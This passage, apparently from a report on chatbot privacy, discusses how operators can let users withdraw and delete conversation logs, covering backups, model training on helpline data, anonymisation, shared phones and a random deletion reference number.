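Conversations remain in backups for longer than the deletion period given in most notices. If the operator deletes conversations after 30 days and keeps each backup for 35, the last copy disappears up to 65 days after the conversation. The notice should give that longer period too. The operator also needs a list of the reference numbers of deleted conversations, without their contents, to avoid accidentally bringing them back when it restores a backup.

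Of the later uses of a log, training a model is the hardest to correct. The BBC reported that in 2021 Loris described what it had learned from nearly 200 million of the helpline's messages as the core of its AI. Asking Loris to delete the messages did not necessarily remove what the software had learned from them. Loris told Politico, however, that its AI had since come to include data from other businesses. Britain's regulator considers that generative AI models can themselves have data protection implications, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*. An operator that can't retrain a model whenever somebody withdraws consent should not train it on the log.

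Anonymising a conversation can also make withdrawal impossible, because staff can no longer find the conversation. Shout keeps phone numbers and messages for up to seven years after a person's last contact, so it may never delete the first conversation of someone who texts once every few years. It keeps anonymised data indefinitely and has used some of it to train a simulated texter that volunteers practise with.

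Data can still be personal when outsiders can't recognise anyone in it. Bevan Brittan reports that, in a case about a cyberattack on the retailer DSG, the Court of Appeal ruled that the test is whether the organisation holding the data can identify people, regardless of whether the attacker can. By that reasoning, an operator that can still match a copy stripped of identifying details to the original may have to treat the copy as personal data and delete it on request.

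### Asking without an account or an email address

Shout's users can withdraw without writing to anyone, by texting the word LOOFAH and confirming. Shout then deletes their personal information unless it has to keep it, for example for safeguarding. Crisis Text Line also chose a codeword at first, and trained its counsellors to give it to anyone who asked. Its users now text DELETE, which a person could guess. Asking for confirmation helps prevent accidental deletions without the need for an unusual word, so a chatbot should accept the ordinary word for "delete" in each language it supports.

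Deletion by phone number creates another problem when people share a phone. In 2022 Shout said its deletion command covered texts from all of a person's conversations. If a chatbot worked that way, Selam could erase her sister-in-law's conversations along with her own. If she had already given the phone back, she would have to borrow it again to send the command, and perhaps explain why.

The reference number suggested earlier for complaints could solve both problems. The chatbot shows a random 12-digit number at the end of a conversation, which works in any alphabet and on any telephone keypad. Selam can enter it later on any device, read it out on a free phone line, or ask a librarian to type it in. With 100,000 conversations in the log and a trillion possible numbers, a random guess has a one in ten million chance of matching a conversation.

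The number should let people delete a conversation but not read it. If Selam's husband found it on a scrap of paper, the most he could do is erase her question. The number should appear without the service's name, and people should be able to use it without proving their identity, because an operator that asks for a passport before deleting a chat collects more personal information than it deletes.

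Some people will lose the number or never write it down. Staff could search by date and the person's description of what they wrote, but they would have to open other people's messages to find the conversation. For anyone who can't ask for deletion, a short storage period has to take the place of withdrawal. The chatbot deletes Selam's conversation after 30 days whether or not she remembers the number, whereas GOV.UK Chat would keep it for 12 months.
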